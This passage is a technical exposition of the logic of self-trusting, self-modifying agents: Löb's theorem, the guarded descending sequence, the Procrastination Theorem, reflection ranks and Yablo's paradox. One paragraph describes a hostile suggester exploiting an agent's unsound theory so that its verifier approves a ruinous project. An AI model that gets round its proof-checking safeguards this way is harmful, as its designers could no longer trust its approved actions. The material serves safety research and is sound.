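*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which discusses both the Gödel machine and the Löbian obstacle, correctly points out that the machine's theorems are comparisons of expected utility. But this doesn't let the machine avoid the obstacle, because the restricted trust axiom at the start of this section also covered only such comparisons, and Löb's theorem still applied.

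A Gödel machine may still be able to rewrite itself. The argument rules out only the natural justification for a rewrite, and some changes may have another one. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. This is plausible if the machine uses the time it saves on its task. If it uses the time for more proof search, it will reach rewrites that the slower machine would never have considered, and it needs some reason to think that those will be good.

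Schmidhuber wrote before Fallenstein and Soares made their criticism, but he addresses the closely related question of what stops later rewrites from being destructive. He says the machine makes the first rewrite only if it has proved that rewrite useful, taking all the later ones into account. This describes what the machine must prove, but the difficulty is whether it can find such a proof. His better defence is that the machine ignores improvements whose value it can't prove. The optimality theorem still holds on this reading, but it would also hold for a machine that never changed anything.

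Schmidhuber's group seems to have come closest to replying in MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with a member of the group who was building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink lists the implications of Löb's theorem among the remaining "possible theoretical hurdles" but doesn't propose a way to overcome them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a more recent design, in which a small independent checker that people trust must verify a proof before the system can modify itself.

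### Why a consistency check is not enough

The full soundness schema and the endless series both lead to contradictions. ψ needs only an ordinary sound theory, so checking for contradictions would miss its fault, which appears only when we ask whether ψ ever rules out an action. Iterated provability also passes that test if T is sound, because the agent then acts only when the action works. However, a parent using iterated provability cannot approve a successor that follows the same rule, and the Gödel machine has much the same trouble with a successor that uses the same theory as the machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repaired series avoids all three faults, but its agents still never press the button.

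## A consistent chain of trust that believes something false

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair keeps the endless series of theories, but each theory's trust axiom now applies to the next theory only if a certain number passes a mechanical test. Every number does pass, so every agent can approve its successor, but none of the theories can prove that every number passes. This unprovability is enough to keep the guarded descending sequence consistent, unlike the unguarded series of the previous section, but every theory in the guarded sequence proves something false.

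### Trust with a condition attached

The test concerns ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let ψ(n) now stand for "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". (It has nothing to do with the criterion ψ(b) of the previous section.) The theory Tn consists of PA plus, for every formula φ, the axiom

if ψ(n), then: if Tn+1 proves φ, then φ.

We will call the condition ψ(n) the guard.

PA can check whether ψ(n) is true for any given n, because this is an ordinary proof check. We will assume from here on that ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Since Tn includes PA, it proves its own guard, so it has the full soundness schema for Tn+1. An agent that uses Tn can therefore vouch for a successor that uses Tn+1.

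The general statement "for every n, ψ(n)" means that ZF is consistent, and PA cannot prove that. ZF proves everything PA proves about numbers, so if PA proved that ZF is consistent, ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would be inconsistent.

The sequence is "descending" because each theory is weaker than the one before. Tn proves everything that Tn+1 does, and it also proves that Tn+1 is consistent, which Tn+1 cannot prove about itself. An agent that uses T0 therefore builds a successor that uses T1, because it can't vouch for one that uses T0. The line of successors never has to end, because there is always a weaker theory for the next one to use.

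### How the guard blocks the contradiction

The unguarded series collapsed because PA could prove that every theory in it proves H, the statement "at least one theory in the series is consistent". That step relied on shifting the indices in one theory's proof of H to get a proof in the next.

In the guarded sequence each Tn still proves H, but its proof now includes a calculation that establishes ψ(n). Adding one to the indices does not turn this into a calculation for ψ(n+1), because that calculation has to decode a different number and succeeds only if that number doesn't code a contradiction in ZF. The calculation can be done in PA for any particular number, but PA can't prove that it succeeds for every number, because that would prove ZF consistent. So PA does not prove that every theory in the sequence proves H, even though this is true, and the derivation stops at this step.

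### A definition with no starting point

The axioms of T0 mention T1, the axioms of T1 mention T2, and so on forever. Recursive definitions normally have a starting case, but this one has none. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that a sequence fitting such a definition exists, and that corresponding theories in any two such sequences have the same theorems.

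We can show that the sequence of theories exists using the same coding technique that produced the self-referential sentence L. We can picture a program that takes a number n and lists the axioms of Tn. For each axiom, it must write a formula meaning "Tn+1 proves φ", so the formula has to describe the program's own code, run on the input n+1. This is possible because a program can contain a description of its own code. The program only has to write a formula about what Tn+1 proves, not find out what it proves, so it never has to work through the rest of the sequence.

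The uniqueness proof uses Löb's theorem, which has so far been only an obstacle. Suppose two sequences, U0, U1, … and V0, V1, …, both fit the definition. Let E be the statement "for every n, Un and Vn have the same theorems".

1. Suppose PA proves E. Then every theory in both sequences proves E, since they all include PA.
2. The axioms of Un and Vn differ only in that one set mentions provability in Un+1 and the other mentions provability in Vn+1. A theory that proves E can exchange the two.
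3. So Un proves all the axioms of Vn, and Vn proves all the axioms of Un. They have the same theorems, for every n, which is what E says.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves E, then E". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves E, and since PA is sound, E is true. As Stiennon notes, ordinary induction would give the same result for a definition with a starting case, but surprisingly the result holds without one.

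The theorem applies only to sequences that PA can prove fit the definition. For the unguarded series, PA can prove that a sequence in which every theory is inconsistent fits, so this sequence is the only solution. With the guard, the inconsistent sequence still fits at 0, 1, 2 and so on, because PA proves ψ for each of these numbers. But PA can't prove that the sequence fits everywhere, because it can't prove that ψ(n) is provable for every n. The theorem therefore doesn't force the guarded theories to be inconsistent.

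### Why the theories are consistent

To prove consistency, we work out what the sequence would look like if ZF were inconsistent. Yudkowsky credits Jacob Hilton with a version that works inside ZF. Fallenstein's (2013) *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* adapts the argument to a related sequence.

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent. Then some numbers code proofs of 0 = 1 in ZF. Let k be the smallest of them.
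2. PA can check that ψ(k) is false. All the trust axioms of Tk begin with "if ψ(k)", so PA already proves them, and Tk has the same theorems as PA.
3. The number k − 1 passes the test, so the theory just before Tk is PA plus trust in PA. The theory before that trusts this one in turn, and so on back to T0.
4. The theories from T0 to Tk therefore form an ordinary countdown with PA at the end. PA is sound, so the axioms that express trust in it are true, and the theory that contains them is sound as well. Repeating this k times shows that T0 is sound, and therefore consistent.

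ZF can prove that PA is sound and can carry out the whole argument, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

Suppose that T0 is inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T0. This can be checked in ZF, so ZF proves that T0 is inconsistent. By the conditional above, ZF then proves its own consistency, which is impossible if ZF is consistent. So T0 is consistent.

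The other theories in the sequence are consistent because T0 is. If Tn+1 were inconsistent, Tn could prove this by checking the proof of 0 = 1 in Tn+1. But Tn also proves, from its trust axioms, that Tn+1 is consistent, so Tn would be inconsistent too. Repeating this argument for each earlier theory would make T0 inconsistent, which it is not.

### The theorem that ZF is inconsistent

The countdown in this proof was hypothetical, since it depended on ZF being inconsistent. But T0 proves that ZF is inconsistent. Yudkowsky credits the discovery to Herreshoff, and reports that one premise of the original derivation, about shifting proofs from one theory to the next, met with doubts. The following route to the same conclusion shifts proofs only after removing the guard:

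1. Let C be the statement "ZF is consistent", and add C as an axiom to every theory in the sequence.
2. C says that every number passes the test. Each enlarged theory can therefore prove its guard from C, with no calculation about a particular number, and so it trusts Tn+1.
3. It also trusts the enlarged version of Tn+1. If Tn+1 plus C proves φ, then Tn+1 proves "if C, then φ". This conditional is true by trust in Tn+1, and C is an axiom, so φ follows.
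4. The enlarged theories therefore form an unguarded series, built on PA plus C instead of PA. By the argument of the previous section, they are all inconsistent.
5. If adding C to Tn leads to a contradiction, then Tn refutes C. So every theory in the guarded sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent.

So T0 proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but also proves that ψ fails for some number. This makes it ω-inconsistent, like the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and both theories avoid contradiction by never proving which number it is. The falsehood in that theory was itself an axiom, while each axiom here only expresses trust in the next theory. Some of these axioms are still false, because T1 proves that ZF is inconsistent, and T0 has an axiom saying that if T1 proves ZF is inconsistent, then it is.

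The derivation also shows why the guard refers to a theory as strong as ZF. Suppose ψ(n) meant that n does not code a contradiction in PA. By the same five steps, T0 would prove that PA is inconsistent. But T0 trusts T1, which includes PA, so T0 would also prove that PA is consistent, and T0 would be inconsistent. The guard therefore has to express something that the theories in the sequence can't prove by trusting one another.

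The test need not mention set theory. Fallenstein points out that the test in his related sequence can be that n does not code a contradiction in T0 itself, and the same change works here. If T0 were inconsistent, the first proof of a contradiction would turn the sequence into a countdown, and T0 would be consistent after all. So T0 is consistent, and the five steps above show that it proves its own inconsistency.

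### An agent that expects its line to end

Suppose somebody offers an agent that uses T0 a version of the earlier bell machine that searches the proofs of ZF and rings the bell when it finds a proof of 0 = 1. T0 proves that the search will halt, so if the agent's goal is to make the bell ring, it switches the machine on, but the bell never rings.

The agent's only mistake is believing that the bell will eventually ring. If we ask whether it will ring within a million steps, or by any other deadline, the agent can simulate the steps up to that point and correctly answer that it won't.

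Agent 0 makes a similar mistake about its successors. Because T0 proves that ψ fails for some number k, agent 0 concludes that Tk has no usable trust axioms and proves no more than PA. Agent k would then be unable to approve its successor in the usual way, and the line would end there. So agent 0 believes that the line will end at some unknown finite time, although it can also prove that the line doesn't end at agent 0, at agent 1, or at any other agent we name. Every later agent believes the same about the line from its own position onwards. This belief is false, because there is always a next agent with a working trust axiom.

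### The button at a nonstandard time

Suppose agent n uses Tn and presses the button unless the suggester supplies a valid proof in Tn that a later agent will press. The suggester submits the same kind of proof at every step:

1. A calculation shows that ψ(n) is true, so everything Tn+1 proves is true.
2. Agent n+1 either presses or has a valid proof in Tn+1 that an agent after it presses.
3. Either way, an agent after agent n presses.

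The verifier accepts this proof as long as the calculation in line 1 is correct. It is correct for every n, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button.

If some number k had failed the test, the verifier would have rejected the proof at step k, and agent k would have pressed the button. So with this suggester, an agent presses exactly when its number codes a contradiction in ZF. PA can prove that somebody presses the button if and only if ZF is inconsistent, so the agents' false belief that somebody will press is equivalent to their false belief that ZF is inconsistent. If they really were in a countdown, they would be right to wait, because the last agent would have no trust axiom to use and would press.

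The agent that uses ZFC avoided the paradox because its program never changes. If it waits once, it always waits, so a single argument covered every step. In the guarded sequence, T0 can prove that any particular agent waits by running through that agent's verification. To prove that all of them wait, T0 would have to prove that ZF is consistent, but it proves that ZF is inconsistent. An outside observer who accepts that ZF is consistent can see that no agent ever presses the button.

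A model of T0 shows how the agents' beliefs fit together. T0 is consistent, so it has models, and in each of them some number codes a contradiction in ZF. No ordinary number does, so every model of T0 is nonstandard. By a theorem in Yudkowsky's note, the same is true of any endless series of theories extending PA in which each proves the soundness of the next. Let k be the smallest number that fails the test in one of T0's models. In that model, every agent before k waits, agent k presses, and everyone who waited was right to expect a later press.

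But k is one of the extra numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. Its predecessor, k − 1, is also an extra number, and so on, so we can count down from k forever without reaching an ordinary number. An agent that starts at step 0 and takes one step at a time never reaches step k. The theorem "somebody presses the button at some time" is true in the model only because the model includes times the agent never reaches.

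Rewriting the goal as "somebody presses at an ordinary time" doesn't fix this, because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in such a model. If one did, it would be true of 0, and whenever it was true of a number, it would be true of the next. Induction holds in the model, so the formula would be true of every number in it, including k, which is not ordinary.

### Weaver's demand

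Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim that the guarded sequence meets a demand Weaver made of rational agents. In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, Weaver considers an attempt to specify exactly which statements some rational person would accept. He argues that if we can show that the person would accept every statement in a certain set, then the person should be able to see this too, and so go beyond the set.

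Weaver was disputing a claim about predicativists, who reject sets defined in terms of a totality that includes them. Logicians had argued that a predicativist can accept each ordinal (a number that continues counting into the infinite) below one called Γ0, but not Γ0 itself. Their formal systems included a method for reaching every ordinal below Γ0. Weaver replied that a predicativist could understand this method as well as anyone else, and would then have a way to reach Γ0. He repeated the point in *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009), where he found it hard to imagine what could lead anyone to accept every instance of the relevant inference but not the general assertion.

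For a formal theory, the demand is that if the theory proves that φ(n) is provable for every n, it should also prove "for every n, φ(n)". The guarded sequence satisfies a version of this for neighbouring theories. If Tn proves that Tn+1 proves φ(n) for every n, Tn can use its trust in Tn+1 to conclude that φ(n) is true for every n.

No single theory in the sequence satisfies the demand for its own proofs. Weaver calls a theory that does satisfy it "reflectively coherent", and in his reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff he showed that no consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic has this property. The counterexample is the gap described earlier, with the theory's own consistency as the generalisation. So Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's claim is correct only if we may use one theory to judge another's proofs.

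Even then, the sequence meets the demand in a strange way. T0 proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance, and so does T1, yet T0 refutes the generalisation. This doesn't violate the two-theory version of the demand, because T0 doesn't prove that T1 proves every instance. T0 proves that ψ fails for some number and, since it trusts T1, that T1 doesn't prove ψ for that number. Weaver assumed that a rational person who would accept every instance could come to see that they would. An agent that uses T0 accepts every instance but is certain that its successor would not accept all of them.

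### Whether a hidden falsehood matters

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff defend the sequence by arguing that the false belief may never be exposed in practice. This is plausible, because no finite search can refute the claim that a search will eventually succeed, and the agents are right about every search with a deadline. PA can settle whether a given program halts within a given number of steps, and T0 is consistent and includes PA, so T0 can't prove the wrong answer. The agent would therefore never lose a bet on whether a contradiction in ZF would turn up by a certain date.

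A false belief can do damage without being exposed. In the button problem, no agent ever observes anything that conflicts with its theory, so nothing prompts the agents to reconsider, and the button is never pressed.

Their designers can't correct the false belief by adding "ZF is consistent" to the agents' axioms, either. That addition is the first step of the derivation above, and it makes every theory in the sequence inconsistent. To add the statement safely, the designers would also have to give up some of the trust axioms.

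Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not accept the sequence as a solution because its theories are unsound. Fallenstein makes the same objection, and in his own sequence each theory avoids the problem by proving only that the next is consistent. Unsoundness is a serious problem for the suggester-verifier design, whose safety depended on the agent's theorems being true. If the agent's theory were T0, a hostile suggester could propose spending everything the agent has on a project that pays out when somebody finds a contradiction in ZF. The verifier would accept the suggester's proof if the promised payout were large enough and the agent didn't mind waiting.

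## Why no endless chain of true theories can vouch for one another

If a program can list an endless series of theories extending PA, and each theory trusts the next, then every theory in the series proves something false. Yudkowsky named this result the Procrastination Theorem and credited it to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The false belief in the guarded descending sequence is therefore not due to an unlucky choice of guard.

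As he puts it, if each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the soundness of the next, they all have only nonstandard models. So the ordinary numbers are not a model of any theory in the series, and each theory has at least one false axiom. The theories can still be consistent, as those in the guarded sequence are.

A theory that trusted itself would form such a series on its own, with T followed by T forever, so the theorem implies that no sound theory trusts itself. We already knew this from Löb's theorem. The theorem on series also shows that changing the theory at every handover does not help, whichever replacements the designer chooses.

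### The proof

Suppose a program can list the axioms of Tn when given n. PA can then express "Tn proves φ" with n as a variable, and Gödel's coding lets us define a property press(n) such that:

press(n) holds exactly when Tn does not prove "press(m) holds for some m greater than n".

We can read press(n) as "agent n presses the button". Agent n presses unless its theory proves that a later agent will. Each statement press(n) is therefore about all the later ones, as in Yablo's paradox, a relative of the liar paradox.

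The theory Tn can now reason as follows:

1. Agent n+1 either presses or does not.
2. If it presses, then some agent after n presses.
3. If it does not press, then by definition Tn+1 proves that some agent after n+1 presses.
4. By trust in Tn+1, some agent after n+1 does press, and that agent also comes after n.
5. In both cases, some agent after n presses.

So Tn proves that a later agent presses, and by the definition of press(n), agent n does not press. This is true for every n, so nobody ever presses, and the statement that Tn proved is false.

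This also explains the nonstandard models. PA can check each of these proofs, so it proves that agent 0 does not press, that agent 1 does not press, and so on. Every model of T0 satisfies all these statements and also "some agent presses", so the agent that presses must have a nonstandard number. T0 is therefore ω-inconsistent, as it was in the guarded sequence.

The proof holds even if nobody builds the agents, because press(n) is only a formula about what the theories prove. The theories would still contain this falsehood if a designer intended the series for agents that do something else, such as proving theorems or running a power station.

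### How much trust the proof needs

The proof uses the soundness schema once in each theory, for the statement "some agent after n+1 presses". To confirm that an agent presses, we would have to know that none of the infinitely many proofs in its theory shows that a later agent will. The statement therefore says that some number has a Π1 property, which makes it Σ2, a more complicated form than Σ1. The proof would still work if each theory trusted the next one only about Σ2 statements.

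An endless chain of sound theories is possible if the trust is much weaker. In Fallenstein's consistency-only sequence, every theory is sound, and each proves only that the next is consistent. But a result usually credited to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay limits even this kind of trust. If PA proves, as one general statement, that every theory in a series extending PA proves the next consistent, then all the theories are inconsistent, by the same argument that ruled out the unguarded series.

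Fallenstein notes that PA can't prove this general statement about the consistency-only sequence, although it can confirm every instance.

Trust about Σ1 statements is stronger than trust in consistency, and an endless series of sound theories can have it too. The guard of the previous section would not work here. Trust about Σ1 statements is enough for the five-step derivation there, so the theories would still prove that ZF is inconsistent. A different guard does work. Assume that everything ZFC proves about numbers is true, and let θ(n) be the statement

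"if n codes a proof in ZFC of a Σ1 statement, then that statement is true".

Let Tn consist of PA plus the axiom "if θ(n), then every Σ1 statement that Tn+1 proves is true". Each θ(n) is true, and a single example is enough to confirm it, so PA proves it. Tn therefore trusts Tn+1 about Σ1 statements. The theories are also sound:

1. Suppose θ fails for some number. As in the guarded sequence, the first failure turns the series into a countdown that ends in a sound theory, so T0 is sound. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if θ ever fails, T0 proves no false Σ1 statement.
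2. Now suppose T0 really did prove a false Σ1 statement φ. Add "not φ" to ZFC. The enlarged theory can check T0's proof of φ, so by step 1 it proves that θ never fails, or in other words that every Σ1 theorem of ZFC is true.
3. The enlarged theory can conclude that ZFC does not prove φ, and hence that the enlarged theory is itself consistent. By Gödel's second theorem it is then inconsistent, which means that ZFC proves φ. But φ is false, and we assumed that ZFC proves no falsehoods about numbers.
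4. So T0 proves no false Σ1 statement. If Tn+1 proved one, Tn would prove it too, by trust. Hence none of the theories proves one, all the extra axioms are true, and every theory in the series is sound.

For a series that a program can list, the dividing line therefore falls between Σ1 and Σ2.

### Agents that search a limited number of proofs

In the theorem, agent n presses only if no proof, of any length, justifies waiting. No real agent could follow this rule, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. Suppose instead that agent n examines every proof in Tn up to some length and presses if none of them shows that a later agent will press.

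We can now check whether an agent presses by running its search to the end, so "some later agent presses" is a Σ1 statement. The argument for waiting needs only Σ1 trust, but the agent has to find the proof within its search limit.

The five-step proof does not repeat the next agent's search, so an agent with a limited search can still find it. If trust is an axiom of Tn, the proof is short, and its length grows only with the number of digits in n. If the search limit starts high enough and grows with the number of digits, every agent finds the proof and waits, so nobody presses. Each theory has then proved a false Σ1 statement.

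If all the agents have the same fixed limit, some agent's number will eventually be too long to write within that limit. That agent can't state that a later agent presses, so it finds no proof and presses the button, which means every earlier agent that waited was right. But the limit doesn't make the theories sound if they fully trust one another, because the original press(n), with no limit on the search, is still a formula in their language, and they still prove the falsehood about it.

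In the sound series with θ, by contrast, an agent that waits has proved in a sound theory that a later agent will press, so a later agent will. The agents can't all wait, because then the first agent's proof would have a false conclusion. So some agent must fail to find a proof, even though its theory trusts the next one about Σ1 statements.

Agent n must prove θ(n) before it can use its trust axiom, and that proof can be extremely long. If n codes a short proof in ZFC that some program eventually halts, agent n may have to find another way to prove that the program halts, such as running it, and this can take longer than the agent's limit allows. The agent then can't use its trust axiom, so it presses. This happens infinitely often under any rule for setting the limits, however generous, as long as PA can prove that the rule gives every agent a finite limit.

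So agents with limited patience do get the button pressed when they use this series of theories. But an agent that can't establish trust in time can't use the series to approve a successor for other jobs either, even though the series is endless.

### Series that no program can list

A reader of Yudkowsky's note pointed out that its proof relies on the unstated assumption that a formula of arithmetic can define which theory comes at each place in the series. Fallenstein agreed. The theorem is false without this assumption, but the assumption always holds for machines that choose their successors by running a program.

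To build a counterexample, we need an unusual ordering of the whole numbers. A program can tell which of any two numbers is lower in the ordering, which contains endless descending sequences. But no program could list one of those sequences, even given a complete record of which statements of arithmetic are true. Solomon Feferman and Clifford Spector studied orderings of this kind in 1962, and *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) uses a related class of orderings in one proof.

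For each number a, let Ra be PA plus the soundness schema for Rb, for every b below a in this order. All of these theories are sound:

1. Suppose Ra has a false axiom. It must be a soundness axiom for some Rb with b below a, so Rb proves something false.
2. Rb must then have a false axiom of its own, and the argument applies again to some theory lower down.
3. A program with access to the truths of arithmetic could follow these false axioms downwards forever. It would list an endless descending sequence, which is impossible in this order.

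But the order does have endless descending sequences, even though no program can list the terms of any of them. Any such sequence gives an endless series of sound theories, each with the full soundness schema for the next. Every theory in the series still has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms.

Agents can't use this exception. Suppose a parent that uses Ra picks its successor's theory by running a program that finds some b below a. If every later agent did the same and the line never ended, a program could list their choices as an endless descending sequence. No program can list such a sequence, so the line must end after finitely many handovers, as in a countdown.

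The same reader argued that a computable series would be useless in any case, because we can always collapse it into a single computable theory. Fallenstein replied that T0 is already that theory, since T0 can verify any proof in T1 and then derive its conclusion, T1 can do the same with T2, and so on. The reader doubted this for unsound theories, but the argument does not depend on soundness. But Fallenstein denied that T0's greater strength makes the later theories useless. By that reasoning T0 would be useless too, as would any sound theory, because adding the statement that the theory is consistent always gives a stronger one. An agent that uses T0 can build a successor that uses T1, but not one that uses T0. This seems to answer the objection, because the series is meant to let agents hand over to successors, and a stronger theory doesn't help if an agent using it can't approve its successor.

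### Trust about sets of numbers

Proof theorists closed this gap by requiring a stronger kind of trust. Second-order arithmetic extends the language of PA with variables for sets of whole numbers. ACA0, one of its standard theories, proves the same statements about numbers as PA but also proves statements about sets. A Π¹₁ statement has the form "every set of numbers has this property", where the property refers only to numbers and that set. An example is "this order contains no endless descending sequence", since we can code a sequence as a set. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true.

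Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA0 in which each theory proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. A program must be able to list each theory's axioms, but the theorem holds however the sequence is chosen, so it also rules out such a sequence built from Feferman and Spector's orders.

Walsh (2021) mentions in *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* that the proof rests on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An argument of that kind can be short. Let D be the statement that a series of the forbidden kind exists, and suppose that T0, T1, T2 and so on form such a series.

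1. "T1 is Π¹₁-sound" is itself a Π¹₁ statement. T0 proves it and is Π¹₁-sound, so it is true.
2. Let E be the statement that T2 begins an endless series in which each theory extends ACA0 and proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. E is true, and its negation is a Π¹₁ statement, because it amounts to "no set codes such a series". T1 proves no false Π¹₁ statement, so it does not refute E. Therefore T1 plus E is consistent.
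3. T1 also proves that T2 is Π¹₁-sound. Together with E, this gives D. So T1 plus E proves D, and since T1 includes ACA0, the theory ACA0 plus D is consistent.
4. ACA0 plus D can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that ACA0 refutes D.

The failure of endless trust does not depend on odd sentences like press(n). The steps above contain no counterpart to press(n), and self-reference enters them only through Gödel's theorem. Walsh's 2021 paper removes even that, proving a similar result by measuring the strength of theories, without constructing a self-referential sentence. Walsh has to start from a somewhat stronger theory than ACA0, but his result also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list.

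### Every handover lowers a rank

Because these series can't descend forever, Pakhomov and Walsh can give every Π¹₁-sound extension of ACA0 a rank. A theory's rank is the smallest ordinal larger than the rank of every such extension it proves Π¹₁-sound. ACA0 has rank 0. Adding the axiom that ACA0 is Π¹₁-sound gives a theory of rank 1, and adding the axiom that this new theory is Π¹₁-sound gives one of rank 2. An agent whose theory has rank 7 can start a chain of seven handovers, each to an agent whose theory has a lower rank.

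Ranks can also be infinite. Suppose the first agent's theory contains axioms for trusting all the theories of finite rank just described. That theory has rank ω, the first infinite ordinal. The agent can choose a successor whose theory has rank 7 or rank one billion, so nobody has to fix the number of handovers before the first agent acts. But once it has chosen, only finitely many handovers remain. With higher ranks, later agents can postpone the choice too, but any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

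For theories above a certain modest strength, the rank is the same as the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength that depends on which orders the theory can prove free of endless descending sequences. Beyond that point, each handover therefore lowers this ordinal if the parent requires its successor's theory to be Π¹₁-sound. By contrast, Fallenstein observes that in the consistency-only sequence the ordinal stops falling after finitely many steps, although the theories continue to get weaker.

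Pakhomov and Walsh wanted to explain a pattern in mathematics, not to design agents. Logicians find that the theories mathematicians actually use, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, line up by consistency strength, with no endless descents. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, points out that theories in general do not follow this pattern, but that every known endless descent uses theories constructed for the purpose with self-reference or similar tricks. The sequences of Fallenstein and of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff fit that description.

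Walsh quotes a description of the pattern as "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". The pattern is an observation about known examples, not a theorem, because nobody has precisely defined a natural theory. A designer who wanted an endless line of successors might accept artificial theories, but would have to settle for weaker trust, because even artificial theories have no endless descents when measured by Π¹₁-soundness.

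### Trusting a theory under another description

Towsner and Walsh examined how far the corresponding limit on self-trust extends. They considered Π¹₁ statements and their counterparts, Σ¹₁ statements, which say that some set of numbers has a given property. Either kind can apply to the soundness a theory has, the statement that defines its axioms, and the soundness it would have to prove about itself, which gives eight combinations. For sufficiently strong theories, self-trust is impossible in only two of these, while in the other six a theory can prove its own soundness.

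The simplest of these constructions starts with an ordinary sound theory U that includes ACA0. A second theory, V, has the same axioms as U if U is Π¹₁-sound and no axioms otherwise. V is Π¹₁-sound either way, and U can prove this by considering the two cases. Since U is in fact sound, V is U, so a theory has proved its own soundness without contradicting Gödel or Löb.

It can do so only because the definition of V obscures which theory V is. U can't prove that V has any axioms, since that would amount to proving its own soundness. In two of the other combinations, the theory also proves something false about its own contents. Towsner and Walsh show that any sufficiently strong theory of this sort has some theorem for which it also proves that the theorem is not part of the theory it has vouched for.

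A parent that reasons in U could therefore prove that a successor using V would be trustworthy. But to build the successor, it has to give the proof checker an actual list of axioms. If it supplies the axioms of U, it needs to know that they are the axioms of V, and it can't prove that without proving that U is Π¹₁-sound.

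## Yablo's paradox and theories that fail only at infinity

In the proof of the Procrastination Theorem, whether agent n presses depends on what its theory proves about the agents after it, and there is no last agent to settle the matter. Philosophers had already met this structure in the logic of truth. The liar paradox concerns the single sentence "this sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Stephen Yablo, in *Paradox without Self-Reference* (1993), replaced this sentence with an endless list:

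Y0: for every k > 0, Yk is not true.

Y1: for every k > 1, Yk is not true.

Y2: for every k > 2, Yk is not true, and so on.

Each sentence is about the later ones only. Even so, there is no consistent way to decide which of them are true:

1. Suppose some sentence Yn is true. Then every later sentence is untrue.
2. In particular, Yn+1 is untrue, and so is every sentence after Yn+1.
3. But if every sentence after Yn+1 is untrue, then Yn+1 is true, which contradicts step 2.
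4. So none of the sentences is true.
5. But then every sentence after Y0 is untrue, which makes Y0 true and contradicts step 4.

The argument needs an endless list. If the list stops at Y100, then Y100 is trivially true because no sentence comes after it, and all the earlier sentences are false because Y100 is true. Similarly, in the countdown, the last agent presses and all the earlier ones are right to wait.

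No finite part of the list produces a contradiction either. To give Y0 to Y100 the right truth values, we can make Y101 true and every other sentence false. The first mistake is then at Y102, which we made false although every sentence after it is untrue. Choosing a later sentence to be the true one moves the mistake further down the list but never removes it.

### One axiom for each sentence, or one for all

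Ketland (2005), in *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, worked out what a formal theory needs in order to derive the contradiction. James Hardy had already pointed out in 1995 that it does not follow from the list by ordinary logic. Add to PA a new predicate F, where F(n) means "Yn is true", and add a separate axiom for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

F(n) if and only if F(k) is false for every k > n.

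This theory is consistent, by a compactness argument. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so any contradiction would already follow from PA and finitely many of the new axioms. Let n be the largest number whose axiom is among them. If F holds only of n + 1, the ordinary numbers satisfy PA and all of these new axioms, so no contradiction can follow from them.

The theory is nevertheless ω-inconsistent. The first three steps of Yablo's argument work for each number separately, so the theory refutes F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. But it also proves, from ¬F(0) and the axiom for 0, that F holds of some later number.

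Ketland also describes a model, built from a nonstandard model of PA by letting F hold only of b, one of the model's extra numbers. For every ordinary n, F(n) is false and b is a later number of which F holds, so the model satisfies every axiom. The pattern breaks immediately after b, because F(b + 1) is false although F fails for every larger number. The theory allows this because its axioms require the pattern only for the ordinary numbers. In the model for the guarded descending sequence, the agent that pressed the button also had one of these extra numbers.

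A single axiom that begins "for every n" would cover b + 1 too. With that axiom, all five steps of Yablo's argument become a valid proof, and the theory is inconsistent. The informal argument relied on this axiom at step 4, where it moved from refuting each sentence to denying them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* explains that adding the ω-rule would allow this move. The rule lets us conclude "for every n, φ(n)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, which goes far beyond ordinary arithmetic, where every proof is finite.

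The contradiction requires only a transitive ordering in which every item has a later one, not anything special about truth or numbers. In such an ordering, no property can hold of exactly those items whose later items all lack it. *Theoremizing Yablo's Paradox* (2014) treats this as a theorem of pure logic, like the theorem that no barber shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves.

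Ketland then replaces F with a real truth predicate. Gödel's coding provides a formula Y(x) for which PA proves the general statement "for every x, Y(x) holds if and only if Y(k) is not true for any k > x". Whether the theory is consistent now depends on how we express the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. If we add "Y(n) is true if and only if Y(n)" as a separate axiom for each number n, the theory is again consistent but ω-inconsistent, and it proves no new statements of arithmetic. Adding the principle as one general axiom makes the theory inconsistent.

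Ketland concludes that the list is only "ω-paradoxical", not strictly paradoxical. He is right about what follows from the separate axioms. But it is hard to see why anyone would accept all of them and not the general axiom, since the reason for accepting each is the same. Weaver made the same objection about the predicativists.

### Whether the list is circular

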